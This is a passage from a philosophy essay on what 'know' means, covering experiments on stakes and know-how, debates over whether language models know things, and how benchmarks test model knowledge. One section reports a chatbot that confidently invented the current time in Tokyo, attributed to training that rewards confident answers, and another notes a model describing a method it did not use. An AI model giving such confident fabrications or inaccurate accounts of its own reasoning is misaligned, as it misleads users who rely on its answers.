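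Strict invariantists deny that the stakes bear directly on whether someone knows. They can explain the husband's "I don't know" in several ways. Worry may make him less confident, so that he no longer believes firmly enough to know. Or he may know, but saying so would be misleading when the sensible thing is to check. This keeps knowledge simple, but they have to hold that many careful speakers deny knowing things they know, or that many casual speakers claim to know things they don't.

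All three views give "know" a single meaning, but they address only how much evidence a person needs to know a fact. They don't settle whether "know" has the same sense for facts and skills. A person with more at stake may need better evidence to know that the bank is open, but more evidence would not teach the beginner to swim.

### What people say about Bob

The bank cases support contextualism only if competent speakers respond to them as DeRose expects. *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2019) reports a test of this with 4,504 people at nineteen sites in sixteen countries, using fourteen languages. Each person read one of two versions of a story in which Bob tells his wife, "I know the bank will be open." The versions differed in how much depended on the deposit, but in both, Bob had the same evidence, his wife raised the same doubt, and the bank turned out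 to be open. The researchers excluded the 22% who wrongly answered a question about the deposit's importance, leaving 3,530.

More than four in five of these participants said that Bob's statement was true. The stakes made a statistically significant difference at only three sites (Spain, the United Kingdom and Japan), and the difference was small at each. People sometimes answer such questions from the character's own point of view, so the researchers also asked whether Bob knows or only thinks he knows. Fewer people said that he knows when asked this way, but the stakes still made little difference, with 63% saying so when he had little to lose and 58% when he had a lot.

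These results count against interest-relative invariantism, on which Bob should know in one version and not in the other. They are slightly less damaging for contextualism. Contextualists have to explain why people called Bob's own statement true in both versions. But when people say in their own words whether Bob knows, contextualism holds that their own conversation sets the standard, and they had nothing at stake in either version. In both versions, Bob's wife also raised the possibility that the bank would be closed, so the study did not test whether mentioning a possible error makes people less willing to say "He knows", as many contextualists think it does.

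Other experiments did find effects of stakes. Ángel Pinillos described a student, Peter, with an English paper to hand in, and asked how many times Peter has to proofread it before he knows that it contains no typing errors. The median answer was two when errors didn't matter and five when they mattered a lot. But Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer found that the effect remained when they replaced "knows" with "believes", "guesses" or "hopes". They concluded that people were responding to the words "has to" in the question. Chandra Sripada and Stanley found an effect in a story about a woman who is allergic to pine nuts and whose dinner may contain them, but it was less than one point on a seven-point scale, and the average answers stayed near the neutral midpoint.

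Whether stakes seem to affect knowledge ascriptions depends largely on how researchers put the question. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions* reports a study of seventeen populations in eleven countries that used both kinds of question. When the story fixed the evidence, as Bob's does, the stakes had no detectable effect on whether people ascribed knowledge. When people had to say how much evidence someone would need, as with Peter's proofreading, the stakes did have an effect. The paper's explanation is that people's beliefs about when to ascribe knowledge differ from how they actually ascribe it. Buckwalter and Schaffer's result suggests a more mundane possibility, that people think one should check more carefully when more is at stake, whether or not the result is called knowledge. *Are folks purists or pragmatic encroachers?* makes a similar point about the whole literature, noting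 that even where stakes influence judgements about knowledge, it is hard to tell why.

The evidence so far favours strict invariantism over its two rivals as a description of how ordinary people treat stakes. Rose and colleagues conclude more cautiously that strict invariantism deserves to be taken seriously. Their caution is about right, because the failure of an argument for its rivals does not show that strict invariantism is true.

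### What people say about know-how

Experiments on know-how have concentrated on whether someone can know how to do something he cannot do. Bengson, Moffett and Jennifer Wright, in *The Folk on Knowing How* (2009), described a ski instructor who teaches stunts he cannot perform himself. A large majority of participants said he knows how to perform them. The researchers also described a skater who has a mistaken idea of how to do a jump but, because of a neurological abnormality, does it correctly whenever she tries. Most participants said she is able to do the jump but does not know how, much as philosophers say of Susie and Joe. Both results fit the view of intellectualists who separate know-how from ability.

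Later work complicates the case of the instructor. *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Linguistic Variance* (Mizumoto, 2024) describes a survey in which Tsugita and colleagues (2021) asked 75 English speakers recruited online and 149 Japanese undergraduates to mark any sentence that sounded unnatural. In one sentence, a speaker who has read a book on swimming says, "I know how to swim, though I can't swim." About half of the Japanese students read versions with the word for "how", and the others read versions with a word for "way".

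| What the speaker knows how to do but can't | English speakers who found it unnatural | Japanese speakers ("how") | Japanese speakers ("way") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swim | 63% | 16% | 3% |
| Wiggle their ears | 76% | 19% | 12% |
| Spell "silhouette" | about 80% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Solve a puzzle | about 40% | about 40% | about 40% |

The groups differed in age and in how they took the survey, but these differences can hardly explain why they agreed about spelling and puzzles and disagreed sharply about swimming. A later study by Mizumoto and colleagues replicated the result. It also found large differences when people read stories about someone else, such as a student who has never skied, so the pattern is not only due to the oddness of saying such things about oneself. Mizumoto's new experiments suggest that for Japanese speakers, ability is neither necessary nor sufficient for know-how.

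One explanation is that the Japanese sentences are about how one *ought* to swim, which a person can learn from a book. If so, the survey shows that the English phrase has no exact Japanese equivalent, not that "know" has two senses in English. The survey still counts against any argument that treats English grammar as a guide to what know-how is for everyone.

The English results also need reconciling with each other, since most people allowed that the instructor knows how to do his stunts but not that a reader of books knows how to swim. People may have been thinking of how *one* does a stunt, which a man who has taught it for years knows very well, rather than how *he himself* could do it. The sentence about swimming doesn't suggest that interpretation. Instead of asking people directly, Ian Harmon and Zachary Horne (2016) used a memory task to test whether reading about ability brought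 know-how to mind. According to Mizumoto, the English speakers' answers about swimming and ears may fit their results.

If know-how is a kind of know-that, it should be possible to lack it because one's belief is true only by luck, as Smith's is in Gettier's example. Stanley and Williamson imagined Bob, who learns to fly in a simulator from an impostor. The impostor means to give bad advice and has fitted the controls with a device that makes their effects random. By chance the simulator behaves exactly as it should, and through incompetence the impostor gives all the right advice. Stanley and Williamson thought there is a good sense in which Bob does not know how to fly. Other philosophers find this hard to believe, because Bob could take off and land safely.

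Pavese, Henne and Beddor (2023), in *Epistemic Luck, Knowledge-How, and Intentional Action*, tested examples of this general kind and report that people's judgements support the idea that such luck undermines know-how. This is some of the better evidence that knowing a fact and knowing how to do something share more than the word "know". It does not decide between a single definition and family resemblance, because a defender of family resemblance also expects neighbouring cases to share features, and the exclusion of luck could be one of them.

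## Whether the word "know" extends to language models

Few people doubt that human beings, such as the swimmers, pupils and bank customers in these arguments, can know things, but people disagree about whether it even makes sense to ask if a machine can. In the *Blue Book*, Wittgenstein discusses a similar question, "Can a machine think?" He contrasts it with the question of whether a machine could liquefy a gas, which someone might have asked a hundred years earlier and which engineers could answer by building one. He says that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as if we had asked whether the number 3 has a colour.

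In section 360 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, an imagined speaker protests that a machine surely cannot think. Wittgenstein replies that this is not an empirical statement. We say that something thinks only if it is a human being or is like one, although we also say it of dolls. Section 281 makes a similar point about sensations, sight, hearing and consciousness, which we ascribe only to living human beings and to what behaves like them.

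These remarks don't rule out knowledge in a language model. The phrase "what is like one" allows for new cases, and a language model is like a human being in how it uses words, though it has no face and doesn't flinch. The list in section 281 also doesn't include "know". Wittgenstein treated that word as closer to "can", and people readily say that a calculator can multiply.

Wittgenstein was less willing to say that a machine calculates. In *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics* he imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident. An animal walks over the keys, and the machine produces the product of 25 and 20. The number is right, but nobody asked for it or has any use for it. Wittgenstein held that mathematical signs must also have a use outside mathematics, so he had reason to doubt that this was a calculation. The case for a language model is stronger, because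 people wrote the text it learned from and other people use its answers. But critics of machine knowledge stress that these uses belong to the people, not to the model.

### Four things a speaker may mean

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot where Koraku-en is, and it correctly answers "Okayama". She then tells a friend that the chatbot knows its Japanese gardens. In saying this, she could be doing any of four things.

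- *Applying the existing concept.* She thinks the chatbot meets criteria that people already use, as a teacher does when she says that a new pupil knows the capitals of Europe.
- *Extending the concept.* She thinks the existing criteria do not settle the case, and she counts it as knowledge because it is similar enough to familiar cases. Prien's mathematicians did this when they began to call complex numbers numbers. They did not have to revise anything they had said about whole numbers.
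- *Changing the concept.* She adopts new criteria that also alter the verdict on old cases, as lawmakers did when they began to judge death by the brain instead of the heart. If we decided that anything which reliably supplies correct answers knows them, a railway timetable would know when the trains leave.
- *Speaking figuratively.* She means it as a driver means "The car doesn't want to start". She would happily say instead that the chatbot usually gets gardens right, and would feel that she had lost nothing.

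Writers on language models often leave it unclear which of these they are doing. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Large Language Models in Medicine* uses "knowledge" for models "only in a careful and qualified sense", which does not attribute beliefs to them. *Algorithmic Reflectivity in Large Language Models* denies that a model knows people's mental states in the psychological sense, but credits it with "generative knowledge", meaning that it reconstructs those states from patterns in language. The new term leaves open whether generative knowledge is a kind of knowledge, as a hunting knife is a kind of knife, or is not knowledge at all, as a toy gun is not a gun.

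Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, warn that even experts prejudge whether language models have understanding or agency when they use verbs that imply it. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb "says" presents ChatGPT as someone who acts. "Knows" does not imply action, since people know things while they are asleep. A critic who shows that a model never really acts must therefore still explain why it cannot know anything.

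### Paul's argument

In *From task structures to world models* (2023), the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul make the most developed case for saying that language models know things. They grant models *instrumental knowledge*, which they define by what a model can do. They contrast it with the "worldly" knowledge that people have, and ask how far a model could progress from instrumental to worldly knowledge.

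Paul developed the idea on her own in January 2026. Her argument goes roughly as follows.

1. Knowledge comes in several kinds, and simple creatures can have some of them. Her taxonomy starts with *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 nerve cells, and runs up to human beings. Stalnaker's account, on which she draws, makes such a range natural. The worm picks up chemical traces of food and crawls towards them, so it has information that guides what it does.
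2. A language model can have an *instrumental belief*. It carries information and uses it in producing text, whether or not it has any of the other states that go with human belief.
3. It can have a justification too, if it uses its instrument reliably. A navigator's instrument might be a sextant. A language model's instrument is next-word prediction.
4. Take the sentence "Koraku-en is in Okayama". It is true, the model believes it instrumentally, and the belief is justified because next-word prediction is reliable here. The model therefore knows, instrumentally, that Koraku-en is in Okayama.

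This account keeps the three conditions of the traditional analysis but reads "belief" and "justification" in ways that a machine can satisfy. Reliabilists already accept something like her reading of "justification", since they hold that chicken-sexers know things they cannot defend. Her reading of "belief" is more contentious. Anyone who thinks that believing something requires a point of view on the world will say that the model does not meet the belief condition, only one with a similar name.

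The example is a better test than it looks, because a system that merely associated the name with a city might well answer "Tokyo", which has a garden called Koishikawa Korakuen and an underground station called Korakuen. If the model has information about the garden in Okayama, it should also be able to tell a visitor in Osaka to travel west to reach it, or answer that Koraku-en is further west than Kenroku-en, a garden in Kanazawa. A model that answered "Okayama" but failed every such question would be like a student who can recite Hooke's law but cannot use it.

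The reliability of a model's answers also depends on what people write, because next-word prediction gives correct answers where people write the truth and may repeat a misconception where they don't. *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* compares language models with children who copy every detail of an adult's actions, including details that make no difference to the result. Such copying passes on what other people do without checking it. The paper argues that, similarly, nothing in a model's training is designed to seek the truth in the way that perception and causal inference do.

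Language models depend on what other people wrote, but this is a weaker objection to saying that they know things than it sounds. Someone who has read in a guidebook that Koraku-en is in Okayama also depends on what other people wrote, and we say that she knows it. For her to know it, the guidebook must be reliable about gardens, even if the same publisher's advice on restaurants is poor.

Reliability can still break down within a single conversation. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes a chatbot that said it was 3:47 p.m. in Tokyo, then withdrew the answer when the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock. He blames the stage of training in which people compare pairs of answers, because they tend to prefer a complete, confident answer to an admission of uncertainty. Under Paul's conditions, the model did not know the time, even if 3:47 happened to be right. A reliabilist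 can therefore grant that the model knows where the garden is but deny that it knows the time.

DeVilling allows models only "knowledge-like functional states". But he overstates his case when he says their training rewards satisfaction but not truth. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and a confident wrong answer to one of these problems receives no reward.

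Paul still has to say how narrowly to describe the process whose reliability counts. Next-word prediction produces plenty of falsehoods in general, few about famous gardens, and perhaps none about this one garden. Every form of reliabilism faces this difficulty, but it is worse for a system that uses one method for every topic.

### What Paul says models lack

Paul does not treat language models as equal to people. Two of her premises are that they lack world models and *functional linguistic competence*, the ability to use language to reason and deal with the world, as opposed to the ability to write grammatical sentences. Both premises need qualifying in light of recent findings.

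*LLMs and World Models, Part 1* defines a world model as a compressed model of how part of the world works, one that captures causes and can be run to get predictions. The essay contrasts this with a program that learned to play a video game by responding to arrangements of pixels, apparently without any notion of a ball or a paddle. In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus argues that language models lack world models and that this explains many of their failures. One of his reasons is that nobody can point to an explicit data structure in them, such as a database.

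A language model's information can be structured even if the model contains no database. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced what happened inside a language model when it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas between the input "Dallas" and the output "Austin". The model had combined the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas, although neither the question nor the answer named Texas. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with the activity for California, the model produced "Sacramento".

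This is more than a link between words that often occur together, but much less than a model of causes. Nobody could use it to predict what would happen if the Texan government moved to Houston. Paul's premise holds if she means world models in the demanding sense, but fails if she means that language models have no structured information about the world.

The premise about functional competence is harder to defend, because that competence covers several abilities, including reasoning and keeping track of what other people believe. In July 2025 a language model from Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing its proofs in ordinary English, and the competition's graders gave it a gold-medal score. However, Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises research in which models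 did not reliably acknowledge a user's false beliefs. If a woman says she believes that Koraku-en is in Tokyo and asks what she believes, the right answer is "that it is in Tokyo". A model that tells her only where the garden is has not answered her question. The research covers models released before November 2025, and later ones may do better, but it shows how a system can be strong in one of these abilities and weak in another.

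Paul's main conclusion, that models have instrumental knowledge, does not depend on either premise. The premises are her reasons for granting models only that kind of knowledge. If she is wrong about them, models may know more than she allows.

### The map and the abacus

In *LLMs don't know anything*, a letter published in 2024, Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject the whole project of attributing knowledge to language models. A map does not know the way home, they write, and an abacus is not clever at arithmetic. The knowledge needed to make and use such things belongs to the people who do so. A language model, they argue, is likewise a tool with no tasks of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by its users' standards.

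Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction cannot yield an understanding of causes. Suppose you see coloured lights on a wall that repeat in the order green, yellow, red. After red, you can predict green without realising that the colours come from a traffic light outside, or knowing what would stop them. They argue that people get the idea of a cause from their own and others' purposeful actions, and that no amount of observation can replace this. They add that Yildirim and Paul have misused the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, as when a rat finds that pressing a lever brings food.

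Even if the argument about causes is sound, it does not show that models know nothing. A person can know that Koraku-en is in Okayama because she read it or someone told her, without having affected anything there. The argument would at most deny models one kind of knowledge, so the claim in the letter's title depends on the comparison with tools.

That comparison is partly fair. A map cannot answer a question until someone reads it, whereas a model produces an answer that the user may have had no idea how to find. But a calculator does that too, and few people would seriously say it knows the product. Still, something used as an instrument can know things. A blind man relies on his guide dog to get him home, and the dog knows the way. Goddu and colleagues could answer that the dog has places it wants to go. Their premise, then, is that only something with purposes of its own can know anything.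 They assert this vividly, and the map and the abacus fit it. But the map and the abacus also lack most of the other features of a knower, so they don't show that knowing requires purposes.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to critics who dismiss models as "just" next-word predictors without specifying what capacity the models supposedly lack. The letter specifies two, agency and a grasp of causes, so the objection does not apply to it. It would apply to anyone who quoted only the line about the map.

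The original claim about causes has also become harder to maintain. Developers now train many models by letting them act. For example, a model changes a program, runs it, finds that a test fails and changes the program again, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This looks like learning from the results of one's actions, which is what Goddu and colleagues said instrumental knowledge is. They can reply that the program and the test belong to the developers, so the model still performs no actions of its own, but then the argument about causes also depends on the premise about purposes.

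Yildirim and Paul replied in the same journal. The subtitle of their response, *new ways of characterizing and acquiring knowledge*, suggests that they are changing the concept of knowledge as well as applying it to a new case. If so, critics who find that the old criteria exclude machines are describing Yildirim and Paul's starting point, and the argument should be about whether the new usage is a good one.

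### Reliable but unreflective

Sosa's two grades of knowledge suggest a position between Paul and her critics, on which a language model has animal knowledge of where the garden is but no reflective knowledge of it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, describes models in a way that fits this position well. On Hila's account, their information comes close to being justified by reliabilist standards, but they have no access to well-grounded reasons for it. They pass on information whose basis people have already established.

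But Hila holds that only justification through reasons the knower can grasp produces knowledge, so he does not credit models with even a lower grade of it. He also worries that people who rely on models will stop trying to understand what they are told. A follower of Sosa could accept Hila's whole description of how models work and still say that they know things, so no experiment on a model would settle their disagreement.

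Animal knowledge in Sosa's later sense depends on the believer's own competence, so reliability alone is not enough. It is unclear whose competence explains the model's answer about Koraku-en, though much of the credit seems to belong to the people who wrote about the garden. A visitor who asks a local the way to the station also gets a true belief mainly through someone else's competence, and we still say that she knows the way. If she contributes enough by choosing whom to ask and understanding the reply, anyone who claims that models know things has to find something comparable in how a model selects from its training text.

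Hila sets three conditions for reflective knowledge. Rational agents understand the basis on which they count a claim as true. Where they can't, they consistently evaluate how reliable their sources are. And they have a duty to do both in the areas where they are competent. A researcher could look for the first two in a model's behaviour, for example by giving it two conflicting guidebooks and information about who wrote them. But an experiment cannot detect a duty, so the third condition may exclude every model, however well it performs.

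### Proofs as grounds

Those who deny that models have reflective knowledge often say that a model cannot give grounds for its answers. It can produce text that looks like grounds. Lindsey and colleagues had a model add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When asked how, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. But the researchers found that it had used two parallel paths internally, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out the last digit. The method it described justifies the answer but is not how the model reached it.

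People do this too, and in mathematics it may not matter. A proof supports a theorem however the mathematician came to think of it. Proofs can also be written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author writes out every step so that a small checking program can accept or reject the whole proof, which leaves little room for a fluent but mistaken argument to pass.

Models have produced such proofs of new results. In *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), Nat Sothanaphan describes how two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Harmonic's Aristotle, solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős by producing a Lean proof. The problem is to determine when one product of factorials divides another. (The factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1.) Sothanaphan then translated the proof into ordinary mathematical prose.

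This proof refutes the charge that models cannot produce adequate grounds. But the checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. People had to decide whether that statement was the question Erdős meant to ask, because his wording had left that unclear. The checker also doesn't show how much the person operating the systems contributed, and outsiders depend largely on the participants' reports for that. Nor can it show that no earlier mathematician had found a similar argument. When a company publishes a model's proof only in prose, the proof has not been through the checker, and its standing depends on whether independent mathematicians have read it closely.

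Producing a proof is also not enough for knowing the theorem, just as one correct answer was not enough for knowing Hooke's law. A program could generate random strings of symbols until Lean accepted one as a proof, and nobody would say that it knew why the theorem was true. Someone could test a model the way a teacher tests a pupil who may have copied, by changing the problem slightly or by removing a step and asking what has gone wrong. If the model did as well as a good student, a critic who still denied that it understood the proof would have to name something that performance cannot reveal, and say whether we require it of students.

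### From "learning" to "knowing"

Hardly anyone objects to the phrase "machine learning". Vazquez Hernandez argues that "learning" covers machines by family resemblance, and that using the word for them does not imply that they have a mind. This is plausible. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook gives a standard definition in which a program learns if its performance at some task improves with experience. Such programs share this improvement with a child who practises swimming and a rat in a maze, even though the rat, unlike the child, can't tell you about it.

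A machine's having learned something does not imply that it knows it, because computer scientists use "learn" for a change in performance, which carries no guarantee of truth. In ordinary use, people can learn only what is true, and they normally know what they have learned until they forget it. Nobody can learn that whales are fish, because whales are not fish. A person who has learned that Koraku-en is in Okayama therefore normally knows this, but the same does not follow for a model. Computer scientists readily say that a network has learned something false. In 2016 Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier on pictures in which the wolves had snow behind them and the huskies did not, and it learned to label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

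Vazquez Hernandez's method may still apply to language models. One would lay out uses of "know" and look for those that a model's case resembles. Know-how is the easiest place to start, since people say that a program knows how to play chess and mean little more than that it plays well. The next case could be a model that answers varied questions about a garden, and the one after that a model that supports its answers with sources or a proof. Each case shares something with the one before. But resemblance alone does not bring a case under a concept, as the example of war and tennis showed, so someone also has to say what purpose extending "know" to models would serve.

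On Craig's account, a model that is reliable about gardens would count as knowing about them, because it is an informant worth picking out. His account also suggests caution, because a traveller who hears that someone knows Okayama well expects him to say so when a question goes beyond what he knows. The chatbot that gave the time in Tokyo did not do this. Calling a model knowledgeable would mislead the traveller if she then expected it to admit ignorance and it did not. It would mislead her less if developers trained models to do so.

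### Facts and criteria

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the disputes about language models to deep disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. That is true of some of them, but others are open to ordinary investigation. One way to sort them is to ask whether the dispute would remain if both sides agreed about everything a model does and how it works.

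| Dispute | What could settle it | About facts or criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Are a model's answers about Japanese gardens reliable? | Many varied questions about gardens | Facts |
| Did the AI systems find the Erdős proof without human ideas? | A full record of how people used them | Facts |
| Do language models have world models? | Experiments, once people agree how much structure a world model needs | Both |
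| Does reliable true belief without reflection count as knowledge? | Nothing further about the model | Criteria |
| Can something with no purposes of its own know anything? | Nothing further about the model, if both sides agree that it has none | Criteria |

A criterion for knowledge has consequences for other cases, so the choice between criteria is not a matter of taste. If Hila denies knowledge to a language model because it cannot reflect on its reasons, he must also deny it to the chicken-sexer, and probably to the dog that finds its way home. Those who grant a model knowledge because it is reliable have the opposite problem. In Lehrer's example, people argue about whether Mr Truetemp knows the temperature, but nobody suggests that the device in his head knows it, though the device is just as accurate. A defender of machine knowledge has to say what a language model has that the device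 lacks. The natural answer is that the device can only deliver a number, whereas a model can use the fact about Koraku-en to direct a visitor from Osaka or correct someone who has confused the garden with the one in Tokyo.

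## What tests of a language model's knowledge measure

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues tested language models on sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Germany is __". If a model filled the gap with "Berlin", they counted it as knowing the fact. Many researchers have since used this test, which is easy to run on thousands of facts. But a model that passes it may still answer "Hamburg" when the sentence begins "The city which is the capital of Germany". To say whether such a model knows the capital, a researcher needs a view about what knowing a fact requires.

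### Five definitions turned into tests

*Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) takes five definitions of knowledge from philosophers and works out what each would require of a language model.

| Definition | What the model needs in order to know P | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | P is true, and the model believes P, everything that follows from P, and nothing that conflicts with P | Measure its confidence in P, in what follows from P and in what conflicts with P |
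| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | P is true, and the model believes P and has a justification that people can at least partly interpret | Measure its confidence in P, then find training text that states P or reasoning that correctly supports it |
| Knowledge as basic (Timothy Williamson) | P is in the model's "knowledge bank" | None, since the researchers recommend using another definition |
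| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | P is true, and the model believes P only because it aims at the truth | Trace P to a reliable text, and show that the model can tell such texts from unreliable ones or is really using the text |
| Correct prediction (J. L. Austin) | The model probably knows P and the relevant things that follow from it, in the true-belief sense | As for true belief, but only for relevant consequences and allowing for exceptions |

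Some of the attributions are loose. Nozick is best known for replacing justification with other conditions, such as that the person would not have believed P if P had been false. Williamson does not think of knowledge as the contents of a store. But the quality of the tests doesn't depend on who first proposed the definitions.

Fierro and colleagues use "believes" to mean that the model has high confidence in P compared with the alternatives. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue, in a 2025 paper that Millière and Buckner summarise, that none of the three usual ways to measure this confidence is reliable. If researchers ask a model how confident it is, its reply varies because models generate text partly at random. If they ask a question many times and count the answers, the count depends on settings that the user controls. And the probability that a model assigns to a string of words is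 not obviously its confidence in the claim that the words express.

Fierro and colleagues applied their tests to Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, using the fact that platypuses are mammals. The model answered that they are and that they have fur, but also that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not. Together, the last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the researchers concluded that the model did not know the fact in the true-belief sense. When they asked it to explain step by step, it correctly listed what platypuses share with other mammals and added that they belong to a small group of mammals that lay eggs. It therefore knew the fact in the justified-belief sense. It also knew it in Austin's sense, because "Mammals do not lay eggs" is right about nearly all mammals.

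The example shows how much the verdict depends on the definition, but the charge of contradiction is weak. People say "Mammals do not lay eggs" in the way they say "Birds fly", without meaning that there are no exceptions, and a zoologist might say it to a child. The true-belief definition is also too strict for people. By that definition, a person would know the axioms of arithmetic only if they believed every theorem that follows from them. Austin's version avoids this by counting only relevant consequences, but researchers then have to decide which consequences are relevant.

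In the same paper, Fierro and colleagues report a survey of 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. The percentages in the table exclude respondents who were neutral or undecided.

| Statement or question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge is true belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Knowledge is justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
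| Knowledge is basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Knowledge comes from intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge is belief that helps to make correct predictions | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |
| Can non-human entities know things? | 22% no | 7% no |
| Should the definition differ for humans and non-humans? | 33% yes, 30% no | 44% yes, 34% no |
| Do language models know things now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
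| Could language models know things in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

With roughly 53 philosophers and 38 computer scientists, one person's answer moved a percentage by two or three points, and the respondents were volunteers. The wording may also have affected two results. The statement on true belief left out the requirement about consequences, and the statement on prediction used the word "useful", which some people may have taken to mean that all knowledge has to serve a practical goal.

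In the last two rows, far fewer philosophers said no about what is possible in theory than about the models of 2024. So some who deny that current models know things seem to think the models fall short of a standard that another machine might meet.

Two later definitions are based on what researchers can measure. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) treats knowledge of a fact as a matter of degree that depends on how well a model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) counts a model as knowing a fact only if it answers several questions about that fact.

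### One fact and several verdicts

Calderon and colleagues test separately whether a model has stored a fact and whether it can recall it. One example is the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. To test for storage, they give the model the Wikipedia text that leads up to such a fact, stop just before the answer, and check whether the model continues correctly. In a second version, they replace the unfinished sentence with a question. To test for knowledge, they ask four differently worded questions without the text, two asking for the club and two for the band.

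A model answers each question eight times. Its grade on a question is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect answers, and it passes the question if the grade is above 0.5. The model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of the two storage tests. It *knows* the fact only if it passes all four questions.

The next table shows how an imaginary model might do. *Thinking* here means text that a model writes before it gives its answer.

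| Test | Question | Imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | Right |
| Paraphrase | At which club did Oasis first perform? | Right |
| Reversal | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk? | Wrong |
| Reversal with four bands to choose from | The same | Right |
| Reversal with thinking | The same | Right |
| Inference | In which city did Oasis play their first gig? | Right |

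A researcher who requires only one correct answer will conclude from the first row that this model knows where Oasis first played, and one who also requires correct answers to paraphrases of the question will agree. Calderon and colleagues would say the model knows the fact with thinking but not without it. If they accepted multiple-choice answers, they would not have to mention thinking.

One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, both released in 2025, encoded 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third without thinking, and only 11–12% with thinking. Of the facts it had encoded, GPT-5 recalled 83% when asked in the original direction and 74% when asked in reverse. But when models could choose the answer from a list, none did clearly worse on the reversed questions. Wording made no significant difference in any of 104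 comparisons. So requiring these models to answer paraphrased questions would hardly change whether they count as knowing a fact, but requiring them to answer reversed questions often does.

The result also depends on the instructions. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding the words "think step-by-step" raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, by a little over 1% on each of two sets of factual questions. The effect is small, but those words contain no information about the world.

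This test's use of "knows" differs from ordinary usage in two ways. First, it is stricter about reversed questions. A fan might always be able to say where Oasis first played but fail to think of the band when a quizmaster names the club. If she says "Of course!" on hearing the answer, her friends would normally say that she knew it but couldn't recall it. Second, the test is more lenient about errors. A model can pass by naming the Boardwalk five times out of eight and other clubs the other three times, whereas we would probably say that a person who did this was guessing.

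Calderon and colleagues have a good reason for their definition. It separates facts a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't recall, which a single score for correct answers does not. Developers may need to train the model on more text to fix the first problem, but they should improve its recall to fix the second. This distinction serves the researchers' purpose, but that is no reason to use the definition when a traveller asks whether a chatbot knows something.

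Passing all four questions shows that a model's answer does not depend on one wording, but not that it comes from a process reliable enough for knowledge. Reliability varies even among facts from Wikipedia. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from little-read pages but recalled only 63% of those without thinking, compared with 85% for popular pages. A reliabilist who says that the model knows facts from Wikipedia therefore has to say which ones. Freire and colleagues also warn that consistent conversation might only strengthen people's tendency to see understanding in a program that lacks it. The warning is fair for feelings or intentions but has less force for facts, because giving the right answer in varied circumstances is part of what we expect of someone who knows a fact.

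None of the four questions tests for inference, and Gekhman and colleagues likewise left related facts out of their definition. This matters because the ability to use a fact in answering other questions distinguishes a model from the device in Mr Truetemp's head. Researchers who edit facts inside models do test for inference. Fierro and colleagues describe how these researchers alter a model so that it names a new team for the footballer Lionel Messi, then ask it which league he plays in and which country he lives in. If the model still gives the old answers, the edit has changed little more than a sentence that it produces. The same questions would be a reasonable test for unedited models.

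### Explaining a concept and using it

Someone who can define a concept may still be unable to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. It then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that did not rhyme, and when asked, it said that the words did not rhyme.

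Mancoridis and colleagues first ask why exams work for people. They represent someone's understanding of a concept as a function *f* that sorts pieces of text into correct and incorrect uses, and they write *f\** for the correct sorting. In practice, people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A small set of questions, which the researchers call a *keystone*, can therefore rule out all the usual misunderstandings, so a person who answers them correctly must have *f* = *f\**. A model may misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, and so answer a keystone correctly even though *f* and *f\** differ. The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the façades known as Potemkin villages.

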